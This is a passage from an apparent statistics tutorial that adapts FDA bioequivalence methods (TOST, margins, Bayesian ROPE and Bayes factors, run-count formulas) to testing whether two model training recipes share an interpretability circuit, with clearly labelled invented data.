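In May 2026 the FDA replaced its 2001 statistical guidance with the final version of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026). *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists average and population bioequivalence among the guidance's topics. The companion guidance for generics, issued at the same time, confirms the 80.00–125.00 limits. The constants given above for scaled margins and population bioequivalence come from the 2021 and 2022 drafts. In its notice of the final statistical guidance, the FDA (2026) says it moved the scaled analysis there from the 2021 draft and mentions no change to the constants.

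Other countries have their own rules for scaling. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree common standards, has been working since February 2025 on M13C, a shared guideline for highly variable and narrow therapeutic index drugs. In September 2025, Zhang, Tampal and Raines (2025) estimated in *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline* that a draft would be ready for public comment in June 2027. They also expected ICH to finish M13B, a sister guideline on when companies can skip trials of additional tablet strengths, in June 2026. ICH adopted M13B, published as *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), on 4 August 2026.

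### Studies too insensitive to find a difference

Although noise makes equivalence harder to show, it is easier to show in a study that is insensitive to real differences. If patients in a trial of two skin creams mostly recover without treatment, a good cream and a useless one will have similar cure rates and pass TOST as equivalent. Trial statisticians say that such a study lacks *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect a difference if there is one.

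A larger sample doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the uninformative difference. For trials that compare products by their effect on patients, the FDA recommends a third group that receives a placebo. If both creams beat the placebo, they are active and the trial could have detected a weak cream. If neither does, their similarity is little evidence that they are equivalent.

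The FDA generally recommends measuring the drug itself in the blood rather than the substances the body turns it into, because the drug's level responds more to changes in the tablet. When companies compare how tablets dissolve in the laboratory, the FDA generally expects evidence that the test can detect important changes in quality.

The same problem arises with models. Suppose the researcher's test items repeat well-known phrases, which the models can complete from memory without using the earlier text. Ablating the circuit then removes 0.03 of recipe A's performance and 0.02 of recipe B's, with very little variation between runs. The interval fits easily inside ±0.08, but these items would have given a similar result even if B's circuit did something quite different. She should show that the items reveal a difference between two models already known to work differently before she relies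 on them.

### Drift through chains of equivalent products

If A is equivalent to B within a margin, and B is equivalent to C, A and C may still differ by more than the margin. For example, a generic that delivers 90 per cent of the original drug's exposure and another that delivers 115 per cent could both pass, but the second delivers 28 per cent more than the first. If each new generic were compared with the previous one instead of the original, these differences could accumulate. Five steps that each lose 5 per cent would leave 77 per cent of the original exposure, below the 80 per cent limit.

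The FDA guards against this by choosing the product that every generic must match, normally the original drug. When the original is no longer on sale, the FDA may choose another product, which adds a step to the chain. Patients can also switch between two generics that no company has compared directly.

Model developers change their recipes often, and small differences between versions can add up. Suppose each of five successive changes reduces the share of performance lost by 0.03. With enough runs, every comparison with the previous version would pass at a margin of 0.08, but the latest recipe would be 0.15 below the original. A researcher who claims that the circuit has survived all five changes should therefore compare the latest recipe with the original. She should keep the original runs and test both sets of runs on the same items.

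### Three ways to set a margin for models

Copying the 80–125 range would be a mistake. If one model is 95 per cent accurate and another 80 per cent, the ratio of their accuracies is 84 per cent, which is inside the drug limits even though the second model makes four times as many errors. For the share of performance lost, the range would allow averages from 0.48 to 0.75 when the reference average is 0.60. Regulators chose their range for blood levels, and a researcher needs to justify a margin for her own measurement.

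The best reason for a margin is that a larger difference would change a decision, which is also the basis of the drug limits. Suppose a researcher has a monitoring tool that reads the circuit's heads. In pilot runs of recipe A, the circuit accounted for about 0.60 of the task, and she would stop using the tool if that share fell below 0.52. This gives a margin of 0.08, the one she has used so far. This reasoning justifies only the lower limit, because an increase would not harm the tool. She therefore needs either a separate reason for the upper limit or a non-inferiority test. TOST works just as well when the upper and lower margins differ.

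Many claims about shared circuits don't affect any particular decision. Researchers test them to learn whether a finding about one recipe holds for another, so a margin based on consequences would be artificial.

**By the spread between runs.** She could instead ask whether changing the recipe matters more than changing the seed. Suppose she takes recipe B as the reference, because other researchers have studied it most. Its standard deviation is 0.05, so the multiplier for highly variable drugs gives

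δ = 0.893 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045.

The eight-run interval, −0.02 to 0.06, fits inside ±0.08 but not inside ±0.045. She can claim that the recipes are similar enough for her tool, but not that they differ by less than this fraction of the seed-to-seed variation. The margin would be 0.036 instead of 0.045 if recipe A were the reference, so she has to choose the reference in advance.

The multiplier comes from drug regulation, and there is no special reason to use it for models. To judge it, she can work out what a difference at the margin would look like in individual runs. If the shares are roughly normally distributed and the true averages differ by 0.045, a random run of the recipe with the higher average will have a higher share than a random run of the other about 76 per cent of the time. With a difference of 0.08, the figure is about 89 per cent. A smaller multiplier would suit someone who considers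 76 per cent too high.

A few runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. With three runs and an observed standard deviation of 0.05, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation is 0.026 to 0.31, so the margin could be from 0.02 to 0.28. With eight runs, the margin could be from 0.03 to 0.09. The FDA's confidence bound allows for this uncertainty, and the eight-run data also fail under that bound. If earlier work includes many runs of the reference recipe, she should estimate the spread from those.

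**A researcher can set the margin as a fraction of the gap to a mechanism known to differ.** Suppose she builds recipe D (also invented), which restricts how far back the attention heads can look. Its models have to relay the earlier sequence forward in several steps, which is a different mechanism. She trains eight runs of D, ablates the corresponding heads and finds an average share of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Recipe A's average is 0.62, so the gap is 0.32, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.28 to 0.36. She had decided beforehand to set the margin at a quarter of the interval's lower end, which gives 0.07. Trial statisticians similarly set a non-inferiority margin as a fraction of an established drug's advantage over placebo. They also use the lower end of the interval, because the true advantage may be smaller than the estimate.

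This method guards against insensitive measurements. If hers could not distinguish D from A, the gap and the margin would both be close to zero, and she could not claim equivalence. Its weakness is that she chooses D. A model that cannot do the task would produce a large gap and a lenient margin, so D should be the most similar recipe she can find that uses a different mechanism.

| Basis of the margin (invented data) | Margin | Equivalent with three runs per recipe? | With eight? | With fifty? |
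|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence for the monitoring tool | 0.08 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spread between runs of recipe B | 0.045 | No | No | Yes |
| Gap to recipe D | 0.07 | No | Yes | Yes |

I would base the margin on how a difference would affect a decision, if there is one to make, and otherwise on the gap to a known alternative. The spread between runs is a useful second standard because it separates recipes that are close enough from recipes that are hard to tell apart.

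### Do scaled margins reward noisy recipes?

If recipe B's standard deviation were 0.20 instead of 0.05, its scaled margin would be 0.18, and some differences that had been too large would become acceptable. A researcher could also widen the margin by measuring carelessly, because scoring each run on only a few items adds noise to the shares and increases the apparent spread between runs.

Under the drug rules, the margin depends on the reference product's variability, so a company cannot widen it by making an inconsistent generic. The company must also show that the reference is highly variable, and the observed ratio must stay within its limit however wide the margin becomes. Researchers can apply the same protections to models by scaling the margin only to the reference recipe's variance, after subtracting item noise, and capping the scaled margin at one based on consequences.

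Noise widens the confidence interval in the same proportion as the margin, so it also helps less than it seems to. If two recipes vary equally and have identical observed averages, each needs at least eight runs for the interval to fit inside ±0.893 standard deviations, whether the standard deviation is 0.05 or 0.20.

The objection does hold for recipes like C. C's standard deviation of 0.52 would give a margin of 0.46, wide enough to count a recipe that barely uses the circuit as equivalent to one that relies on it heavily. C's spread comes from runs that learned different mechanisms, not from variation around a single one. Researchers should plot the reference runs before scaling the margin to their spread, and if the runs fall into separate groups, they should compare how often each group occurs.

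Researchers should not drop a run that doesn't fit just to preserve the margin. The FDA does not let companies exclude a volunteer merely because a statistical test flags the result as an outlier. With rare exceptions, the company needs a record, made at the time, of something that went wrong in the study. For a training run, a logged hardware failure might qualify, but the absence of the expected circuit would not.

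### Arbitrary margins and late ones

Any margin involves judgement, and a critic can fairly ask why a difference of 0.079 is acceptable and 0.081 is not. The same question applies to the 80–125 range. But a researcher who reports "no significant difference" without choosing a margin is in effect using the smallest gap that would have been significant. In the original three-run comparison, that gap was roughly 0.10. It depended on the number of runs and their noise, and nobody had decided that it was acceptable.

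Stating a margin at least lets critics dispute it. Regulators also use one range for many drugs, so a company can't pick a convenient number for its own product. Interpretability seems to have no such convention yet, so an author can still choose a generous margin and defend it afterwards. Reporting the interval as well reduces this problem, because readers can check it against a stricter margin.

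Choosing the margin after seeing the data is a more serious problem. The eight-run interval ends at about 0.060, so a researcher who then chooses a margin of 0.065 is certain to pass, and the 5 per cent error rate no longer holds. She could also run several comparisons and publish only the one that passed. The FDA requires companies to submit every bioequivalence study of the formulation, including pilot studies and failed ones.

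She must fix in advance the rule that sets the margin, but the resulting number can depend on the data. For example, she can use "0.893 times the standard deviation of recipe B", provided that the analysis allows for the uncertainty in that standard deviation. If the results already exist, as they often do for published models, she can take a margin from earlier work on other models, or report the bound that Koobs and Koning propose and let readers judge it.

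## Bayesian ways to support a claim of sameness

Bayesian methods give the probability that recipes A and B are equivalent given the runs a researcher has trained, which is what many readers want to know. TOST instead limits how often she will wrongly claim equivalence. To use a Bayesian method, she first has to state what she believed about the difference between the recipes before seeing the data.

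That starting opinion is the *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the true difference Δ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood (how probable the data are for each value of Δ) and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution of Δ given the data. A 95 per cent *credible interval* contains 95 per cent of the posterior, so if the model and the prior are right, Δ lies inside it with probability 0.95. A particular 95 per cent confidence interval does not support that statement.

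In the invented example, suppose that the shares are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both recipes. Suppose also that the prior is flat in Δ and in the logarithm of the standard deviation, so that no value of either is more plausible than another beforehand. The posterior for Δ is then a t distribution centred on the observed difference of 0.02. Its scale is the standard error, which is 0.037 with three runs per recipe (4 degrees of freedom) and 0.023 with eight (14 degrees of freedom).

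### The region of practical equivalence

Bayesians call the range between −δ and δ the *region of practical equivalence*, or ROPE. Its most direct use is to add up the posterior probability inside it. With three runs per recipe and a margin of 0.08, about 0.09 of the posterior probability lies above 0.08 and 0.03 lies below −0.08, which leaves 0.88 inside. With eight runs per recipe, about 0.99 lies inside.

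The two outer probabilities match the P values of the two one-sided tests, as they always do in this model with a flat prior. TOST requires each of them to be below 0.05. Requiring at least 95 per cent of the posterior to lie inside the ROPE is slightly stricter, because their sum must then be below 0.05. By either criterion, three runs are too few here and eight are enough.

The psychologist John Kruschke has long advocated a different rule based on the 95 per cent *highest-density interval* (HDI), the shortest interval that contains 95 per cent of the posterior. The researcher accepts equivalence if the whole HDI lies inside the ROPE, and concludes that the recipes differ by more than the margin if the whole HDI lies outside it. Otherwise she is undecided. With a flat prior, the HDI is almost the same as the 95 per cent confidence interval, so she is undecided with three runs and accepts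 equivalence with eight. She also accepts it with fifty, although the interval then excludes zero.

The two rules can disagree. If the observed difference with eight runs had been 0.035, about 97 per cent of the posterior would have been inside the ROPE, but the HDI would have ended at 0.084, so she would have been undecided under the HDI rule. Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, recommend reporting the probability itself, because "undecided" covers both an HDI that barely crosses the margin and one that lies half outside it. The HDI also depends on the scale of measurement. The same posterior can give different HDIs for log ratios and plain ratios, but the probability inside a given pair of limits stays the same. The probability seems the better choice for a published claim.

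### The Bayes factor for an exact zero

A *Bayes factor* measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. It is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. A hypothesis that allows many values of Δ needs a prior over those values, because its prediction is an average over them.

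The prior therefore matters much more here than it does for the ROPE. *A Review of Applications of the Bayes Factor in Psychological Research* (Heck, Boehm and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical experiment on extrasensory perception in which 26 of 40 people guess correctly which of two cards hides a picture. If believers predict a success rate between 50 and 60 per cent, the Bayes factor in favour of their hypothesis over pure chance is 2.83. If they allow any rate from 0 to 100 per cent, it is only 1.16, because the vaguer hypothesis spreads its probability over many results that did not happen.

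In 2009, Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues popularised a Bayesian t-test that compares the hypothesis that the difference is exactly zero with an alternative that allows other values. Under the alternative, the default prior for the difference divided by the standard deviation is a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails. A simpler prior makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Recipe D, which uses a different mechanism, averaged 0.32 below recipe A, so the researcher might spread the alternative's probability evenly over differences between −0.32 and 0.32.

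The Bayes factor for exact equality is then the height of the posterior at zero, computed under the alternative, divided by the height of the prior there. With three runs per recipe,

prior height = 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56, posterior height ≈ 8.5, Bayes factor ≈ 8.5 / 1.56 ≈ 5.4.

The data are 5.4 times as probable if the recipes are exactly equal as under the alternative. With eight runs, the Bayes factor is 7.4. Doubling or halving the width of the prior roughly doubles or halves both figures for the same data.

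The Bayes factor of 5.4 measures support for a difference of exactly zero, whereas an equivalence test assesses whether Δ is smaller than 0.08. The Bayes factor compares zero with a mixture of other values, a quarter of which are also smaller than 0.08. A true difference of 0.02 therefore counts as equivalent in the equivalence test but as a departure from the hypothesis in the Bayes factor. If the observed difference stayed at 0.02 as the number of runs grew, the Bayes factor with 50 runs per recipe would still favour exact equality by about 2.5 to 1, even though the ordinary test would reject zero. With 200 runs per recipe, it would be about 250 to 1 against equality, even though the evidence that the difference is negligible would be overwhelming.

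In small experiments, researchers are more likely to make the opposite mistake and read a Bayes factor that supports the exact null as proof of exact equality. Göppert, Meyen and Franz (2024), in *Comparing hypothesis tests using regions of support*, point out that certain small but real effects will usually produce such Bayes factors, depending on the sample size. The claim of equality is then wrong even though the calculation is correct.

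Exact equality is also hard to believe even before any data are collected. Recipes A and B use different optimisers, so they adjust the weights differently throughout training. Their average ablation effects over all possible seeds are two real numbers, and nothing forces them to be exactly equal. The same is true of two published checkpoints with different weights, although their accuracies on a finite test set can tie by chance. Exact equality does hold if one model is a copy of the other, or differs from it only in the order of its internal units, which leaves the computation unchanged. But if the researcher gives exact equality a prior probability of 1 per cent, a Bayes factor of 5.4 raises it to only about 5 per cent.

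Defenders of the exact null can reply that it approximates the hypothesis that the difference is too close to zero for the experiment to detect. That is reasonable when the measurement is coarse compared with the differences in question, but less so as runs accumulate. A researcher who has already chosen a margin does not need the approximation.

### The Bayes factor for an interval

Morey and Rouder (2011), in *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses*, replaced a null value of exactly zero with a small range of negligible effects. They worried that in large samples trivial deviations lead researchers to reject a useful hypothesis. For the two recipes, their approach compares |Δ| < 0.08 with |Δ| ≥ 0.08, the same hypotheses as an equivalence test.

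Liao and colleagues prove a result that makes this Bayes factor easy to compute. If one prior covers the whole range of Δ, then

Bayes factor = (posterior odds that Δ is inside the margin) / (prior odds that Δ is inside the margin).

Bayesian software typically represents a posterior by thousands of random draws, so she can estimate the posterior odds by dividing the number of draws inside ±0.08 by the number outside. A quarter of the even prior from −0.32 to 0.32 lies inside ±0.08, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. The posterior odds with three runs are about 7.6 to 1, so the Bayes factor is 7.6 × 3 ≈ 23.

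The table shows what happens to all three methods when she halves or doubles the width of the prior.

| Range of the prior (invented data) | Runs per recipe | Posterior probability inside ±0.08 | Bayes factor for exactly zero | Bayes factor for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.16 to 0.16 | 3 | 0.90 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| −0.32 to 0.32 | 3 | 0.88 | 5.4 | 23 |
| −0.64 to 0.64 | 3 | 0.88 | 10.9 | 53 |
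| −0.16 to 0.16 | 8 | 0.99 | 3.7 | 100 |
| −0.32 to 0.32 | 8 | 0.99 | 7.4 | 300 |
| −0.64 to 0.64 | 8 | 0.99 | 14.8 | 710 |

As the prior widens, the posterior probability of equivalence barely changes, while the Bayes factors for equivalence grow. Liao and colleagues explain that a wider prior makes the alternative predict the data worse, which raises the Bayes factor, but also makes equivalence less probable beforehand. These two effects nearly cancel in the ROPE calculation. A Bayes factor leaves out the prior odds, so it reflects only the first effect.

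With eight runs, the choice of prior hardly matters, because Bayes factors of 100 and 710 are both strong evidence. With three runs, it can decide the result. If the researcher requires a Bayes factor of 10, she can claim equivalence under the two wider priors but not under the narrowest. She could not claim it using TOST, or using either ROPE rule under any of the three priors.

A Bayes factor threshold of 3 is more lenient than it looks. With the middle prior, a Bayes factor above 3 means only that the posterior odds are better than even, and if the true difference were exactly 0.08, close to half of all experiments could pass. A threshold of 10 would still allow a false claim in up to about 23 per cent of experiments, or up to about 41 per cent with the widest prior. To keep the rate near 5 per cent, the thresholds for the three priors must be roughly 19, 57 and 133. At those thresholds,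 all the three-run results in the table fail and all the eight-run results pass, as they do under TOST.

The Bayes factor still correctly measures how much the data should change someone's opinion, and 23 is a large change for a person who began with prior odds of 1 to 3. But a reader who sees "Bayes factor 23" without the prior might think the chance of error is about 1 in 24, when for someone with those prior odds it is about 1 in 9.

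Interval Bayes factors can also show that a non-significant result is uninformative. Liao and colleagues reanalyse a trial in which 10 men took calcium and 11 took a placebo. The difference in blood pressure was not significant (P = 0.12). With a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation, the Bayes factor was between 1 and 1.4 in favour of a *non-negligible* difference for every prior width they tried. The trial therefore gave almost no evidence either way, and the little it gave was against equivalence.

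### The dispute over which method decides best

In *Decisions about equivalence*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023, online 2021) compared TOST, the HDI rule and the interval Bayes factor. They considered two groups of 50, 100, 250 or 500 cases each, true differences from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations, and margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They tried three prior widths for the Bayesian methods and thresholds of 3 and 10 for the Bayes factor.

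In the smaller samples, TOST and the HDI rule almost never detected equivalence. Even with the wider margins of about 0.2 or 0.3, they generally needed more than 250 cases per group to be useful. The Bayes factor detected equivalence more often, so Linde and colleagues recommended it, especially for small studies. In a summary on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, they acknowledge that it also led to more false claims.

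How much the methods disagree depends on the margin relative to the standard error, so results for those sample sizes are also relevant to an experiment with three runs. With 250 cases per group, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations is about 2.2 standard errors. The margin of 0.08 in the invented example with three runs is also about 2.2 standard errors, because it is wide compared with the spread between runs. A researcher with three runs and a stricter margin would be in the range where the methods disagree most.

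Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, suspected that the Bayes factor had performed better only because its thresholds were laxer. They repeated the simulations with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of settings, adjusting the Bayesian methods so that each wrongly claimed equivalence at the same rate when the true difference equalled the margin. They did this once for a rate of 5 per cent and once for 50 per cent, the second because Linde and colleagues had argued that a balanced method should be near 50 per cent at the margin.

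After calibration, the Bayes factor and the HDI rule detected equivalence almost equally often, whatever the prior width, and almost as often as a frequentist test that is more powerful than TOST in small samples. TOST detected it less often when samples and margins were small. To keep false claims at 5 per cent, the Bayes factor threshold had to be between 4.0 and 196.2, depending on the settings, and the HDI had to contain between 34 and 94 per cent of the posterior instead of 95. Campbell and Gustafson also note that false-positive rates in the original study exceeded 60 per cent at the narrowest margin.

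They don't conclude that Bayesians should adopt the 5 per cent rule, because a Bayes factor threshold has its own justification: it minimises the average loss from errors if the prior describes how true differences arise. With even prior odds, someone who considers a false claim ten times as bad as a missed one should use a threshold of 10. The chance of a false claim at the margin then changes with the sample size, whereas a frequentist holds it fixed.

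In their reply, *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024), Linde and colleagues argue that these results have little bearing on how researchers use the methods in practice. They have a point, since few people calibrate a Bayes factor before reporting it. But this is more reason to be cautious about conventional thresholds, because the uncalibrated Bayes factor leads to the most false claims of equivalence.

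In *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, another team (Göppert, Meyen and Franz) redid the simulations and counted "undecided" as a separate outcome, which the original comparison had merged with evidence of a difference. They report that the interval Bayes factor was undecided more often when the groups really differed than when they were equivalent. This biases it towards equivalence overall, even with equally strict thresholds in both directions. The HDI rule and its counterpart based on confidence intervals did not have this bias.

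For claims about shared mechanisms, the main danger is a false claim of sameness, so a high detection rate is no advantage if it comes from a lax threshold. The choice between calibrated methods matters much less. A researcher who prefers Bayes factors can simulate her planned experiment with the true difference set at the margin and report how often the results would meet her threshold.

### Models with several levels

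*Time for a change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017) compares classifiers using a Bayesian alternative to significance tests. It sets a region of practical equivalence (ROPE) of one percentage point of accuracy either way and reports three probabilities: that the first classifier is better by more than that, that the two are practically equivalent, and that the second is better by more than that.

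Their data come from cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test parts. The training sets overlap, so the results are correlated, which the analysis has to allow for. Under the usual correction, the 100 results from ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation carry about as much information as 8 independent ones. To cover several datasets, they use a *hierarchical* model, in which each dataset has its own true difference, drawn from a common distribution. Knopov and Shvai note that this approach works with folds and datasets, does not control the rate of false claims, and has no formula for the number of runs.

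A hierarchical model for the two recipes would have runs and items as separate levels. Let y be the share of performance lost on item i in run r of recipe g:

y = μ_g + a_gr + b_i + c_gi + e.

Here μ_g is the recipe's average and Δ = μ_A − μ_B. The term a_gr is the run's departure from that average, with standard deviation σ across runs. b_i reflects how much the circuit matters for item i in general, c_gi reflects how much more or less it matters for that item under recipe g, and e is the remaining noise. The model estimates the spread of each set of terms from the data.

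If all runs share the same items, b_i cancels out of the comparison, but the recipe-specific part c_gi remains. Extra runs will not shrink c_gi, so any claim about items outside the test set requires many items. For a claim about the test set alone, the run averages contain nearly all the information in the data about Δ. The item level helps most when runs have different items, or when the researcher wants to know which items the recipes differ on.

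Liao and colleagues analyse a medical example with the same structure, in which patients belong to 22 trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack. Each trial has its own treatment effect, and the question is whether the average effect, measured as a log odds ratio, is negligible. The Bayes factor is 35.6 in favour of a non-negligible effect at a margin of 0.1 and 4.37 at 0.2. At 0.3 it is 0.411, which is weak evidence for equivalence. Liao and colleagues widened the prior along with the margin, so both contribute to the change in the Bayes factor.

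Hierarchical models use *partial pooling*, estimating each group partly from its own data and partly from the other groups. With three runs per recipe, the main benefit of partial pooling is a better estimate of σ. If each recipe has its own standard deviation and flat priors, the posterior probability inside ±0.08 is about 0.79, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Assuming a common standard deviation gives the 0.88 reported above. If dozens of runs of similar recipes had already established that σ is about 0.045, the probability would be 0.94.

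The improvement from 0.79 to 0.94 comes from assuming that recipes A and B vary as much as the earlier recipes, and six runs are too few to check this. If the earlier recipes had suggested a σ of 0.08, the same six runs would give 0.76. The assumption would fail badly for recipe C, where one of the three runs hardly uses the circuit. Pooling would pull that run's estimate towards the other two and hide the difference.

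A prior that looks harmless can also strongly affect the result. For the variance of the trial effects, Liao and colleagues use a standard vague prior, an inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 0.01. This suits their data, but variances between runs in the invented example are around 0.002, and the prior is informative at that scale. It nearly doubles the estimated standard deviation and reduces the probability of equivalence with three runs from 0.88 to 0.68. With eight runs, the probability drops only from 0.99 to 0.97.

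Pooling the recipe averages as well is a worse error, in the opposite direction. Suppose the model assumes that recipe averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, which sounds reasonable. Before any training run, this prior gives a probability of 0.94 that A and B are within 0.08 of each other. Three runs per recipe then raise it to about 0.99 (taking σ as known), and the researcher can claim equivalence. The Bayes factor is only about 8, because most of the support came from the prior. She should therefore report both the prior and posterior probabilities that the difference is inside the margin, and repeat the analysis with wider and narrower priors.

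A hierarchical model can also predict how much two new runs will differ, which tests of averages do not. With eight runs per recipe, the probability that the averages differ by less than 0.08 is 0.99, but the probability that one new run of A and one new run of B will differ by less than 0.08 is only about 0.72. Someone who plans to train a single model with each recipe should care more about the second probability.

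## How many training runs an equivalence claim needs

In the invented example, three runs per recipe were too few to show equivalence at a margin of 0.08, and eight were enough. The researcher could have predicted this before training anything. In October 2026, Knopov and Shvai published a formula for calculating the number of runs to train from a margin and an estimate of the spread between runs.

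### Two sources of noise

The formula combines the two variances introduced earlier, σ² between runs and v from the finite set of items. If every run has its own items, the variance of a measured score is

τ² = σ² + v,

and with n runs of each recipe the standard error of the difference is √(2τ²/n), if both recipes have the same τ².

A larger test set reduces only v, so it saves few runs when σ² makes up most of the variance. In the invented data, τ² is about 0.00205, the average of 0.04² and 0.05². At a margin of 0.08, the formula below gives seven runs per recipe. If item noise accounts for 0.0004 of τ², an infinite test set would reduce that only to six. The researcher does not have to separate the two parts, because the observed variance between runs already includes both.

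Item noise need not be added to the variance between runs when all runs answer the same items, as they usually do, because any difficulty the runs share cancels out of the comparison. The textbook formula for item noise, p(1 − p)/m for an accuracy of p on m items, gives the variance of a score across fresh sets of items, but here the set stays the same. For 25 runs of BERT on a sentiment benchmark with 872 items, Knopov and Shvai found that this textbook variance was 3.6 times the variance observed between runs. All 25 runs had answered the same 82 per cent of the items correctly. Adding the textbook variance to the observed variance would have unnecessarily raised the required number of runs from 5 to 20.

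With a shared test set, she should use only the observed variance, and her claim covers only those items. She can resample the items to estimate how much the result might change with others of the same kind, but she needs more benchmarks to test whether it depends on the choice of benchmark.

### The formula

TOST supports equivalence when the 90 per cent interval fits inside the margin, which means that the observed difference must lie between −δ + 1.645·SE and δ − 1.645·SE. If the observed difference is normally distributed around the true difference Δ, the probability of this is

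power = Φ((δ − Δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((δ + Δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and a negative result counts as zero. When the recipes are truly equal, the first two terms are the same. For 80 per cent power each must be 0.90, which requires δ/SE = 1.645 + 1.282 ≈ 2.93. Substituting the standard error gives

n ≥ 2τ² × 2.93² / δ² ≈ 17 × (τ/δ)².

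Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of runs. If the true difference is not zero, the nearer margin matters most, and the number of runs needed is roughly 12.4 × τ²/(δ − |Δ|)². A true difference of 40 per cent of the margin requires twice as many runs as a true difference of zero, and the number grows without limit as the difference approaches the margin.

These expressions treat the standard error as known. Knopov and Shvai correct for this by using the t distribution, which usually adds a run or two. They do not trust the formula below five runs, so they raise any smaller answer to five. The table applies the corrected formula to the three margins the researcher considered earlier.

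| Margin (invented data) | Runs per recipe for 80% power, true averages equal | Runs per recipe for 80% power, true averages 0.02 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.07 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.045 | 19 | 42 |

Her original experiment used three runs per recipe and a margin of 0.08. Even if the recipes were identical, it had only about a 27 per cent chance of showing equivalence, based on an exact calculation that assumes equal spreads.

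### A published comparison with two runs per method

Knopov and Shvai developed the formula after one of Knopov's experiments was inconclusive. Knopov compared two ways of training a *joint energy-based model*, an image classifier that also learns how typical an image is of its training data. The score was the probability that a model rates a random unfamiliar image as less typical than a random familiar one, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images. The two methods scored 0.702 and 0.708, with two runs each. Knopov judged that a gain below 0.01 would not justify the more complicated method, though he chose this margin only at the analysis stage. TOST gave a P value of 0.33, and the 90 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043.

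The experiment had little chance of showing equivalence. In a simulation with the same spread between runs, two runs per method showed equivalence about 3 per cent of the time, even when the methods were truly equal. Reaching 80 per cent power for equal methods would take 12 runs per method. If the true difference were 0.0056, as observed, 12 runs per method would show equivalence only 36 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent power would take about 42. For equal methods, a margin of 0.005 would require 45 runs per method, and a margin of 0.02 would require five.

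The figure of 12 relies on a spread estimated from only two runs per method, so the requirement could be anything from 4 runs to several thousand. The averages also hide larger differences on individual image collections. The new method was ahead by 0.028 on one of the five collections and behind by 0.012 on another, so equivalent averages would not have meant equivalence on each collection.

### How much real runs vary

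Two public collections show how much the spread can differ. One is a set of 1,000 small image classifiers that share one recipe and differ only in the seed, drawn from the 50,360 networks in *Model Zoos* (2022). The other is the set of 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues pretrained and then fine-tuned (trained further) for individual language tasks. The models in both are old and weak by current standards, but each collection has far more runs of one recipe than most studies have.

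| Models and task | Runs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per recipe for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, CIFAR-10 (classifying images) | 1,000 | 0.487 | 0.014 | 33 |
| BERT, MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 25 | 0.843 | 0.002 | 5 |
| BERT, SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 25 | 0.920 | 0.005 | 5 |
| BERT, RTE (a small benchmark similar to MNLI) | 25 | 0.628 | 0.061 | 636 |

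The spread is about thirty times larger on RTE than on MNLI, although the pretrained models are the same and the tasks look similar. Fine-tuning on RTE is unstable, so even a margin of five percentage points would require 27 runs per recipe. A researcher cannot safely use a spread measured on another task, and probably not one measured on another circuit either.

Knopov and Shvai also used the 1,000 image classifiers to test the formula. They drew two groups of runs from the same recipe, so the true difference was zero, and repeated this thousands of times. At a margin for which the formula requires 12 runs, TOST showed equivalence in 79 per cent of draws, close to the predicted 83 per cent. With five runs, the formula greatly underestimated the rate, predicting 12 per cent when it was actually 38 per cent. When they shifted one group by exactly the margin, the rate of false equivalence claims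 never exceeded 5.5 per cent.

One of their comparisons, like the invented example, involves two recipes that differ only in the optimiser. With ten seeds each, the image classifiers were equivalent at a margin of 0.01 (P = 0.024). With only two or three of those seeds, the researchers would have reached that result 3 or 4 per cent of the time. Giving both recipes the same seeds did not help, because the paired results were slightly negatively correlated. On those estimates, a new experiment would need 18 matched pairs (36 runs), but only 28 runs if the recipes used unrelated seeds.

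The BERT runs also show why each run has to repeat every random stage of training. On all three language tasks, the fine-tuning seed contributed more variance than the pretraining seed. A study that fine-tunes one pretrained checkpoint many times measures only the variance from fine-tuning, so its conclusions apply only to that checkpoint.

### Intervals that ignore the runs

Many papers compute a confidence interval by resampling the test items while keeping the trained models fixed. This is correct for comparing two checkpoints but can fail badly for comparing training recipes. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with a large spread between runs, intervals meant to contain the true difference 95 per cent of the time did so about 53 per cent of the time. Training more runs did not help, because the intervals became narrower but still left out the variation between runs.

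Sellam and colleagues proposed the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which resamples runs and items together. In the simulations, intervals from a similar scheme contained the true difference 84 per cent of the time with two runs per method and about 95 per cent by five to eight runs. Resampling two or three runs cannot reproduce the variation in a whole population of runs, so the ordinary t interval on the run averages is better with so few.

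### Pilot experiments

A researcher who does not know the spread can train a few pilot runs, apply the formula, and then train fresh runs for the test. Knopov and Shvai tried this on the 1,000 image classifiers with pilots of five runs per method. The procedure should have succeeded 80 per cent of the time, but it succeeded only 66 per cent at the wider of two margins and 60 per cent at the narrower. Two-thirds of the pilots led to experiments that were too small.

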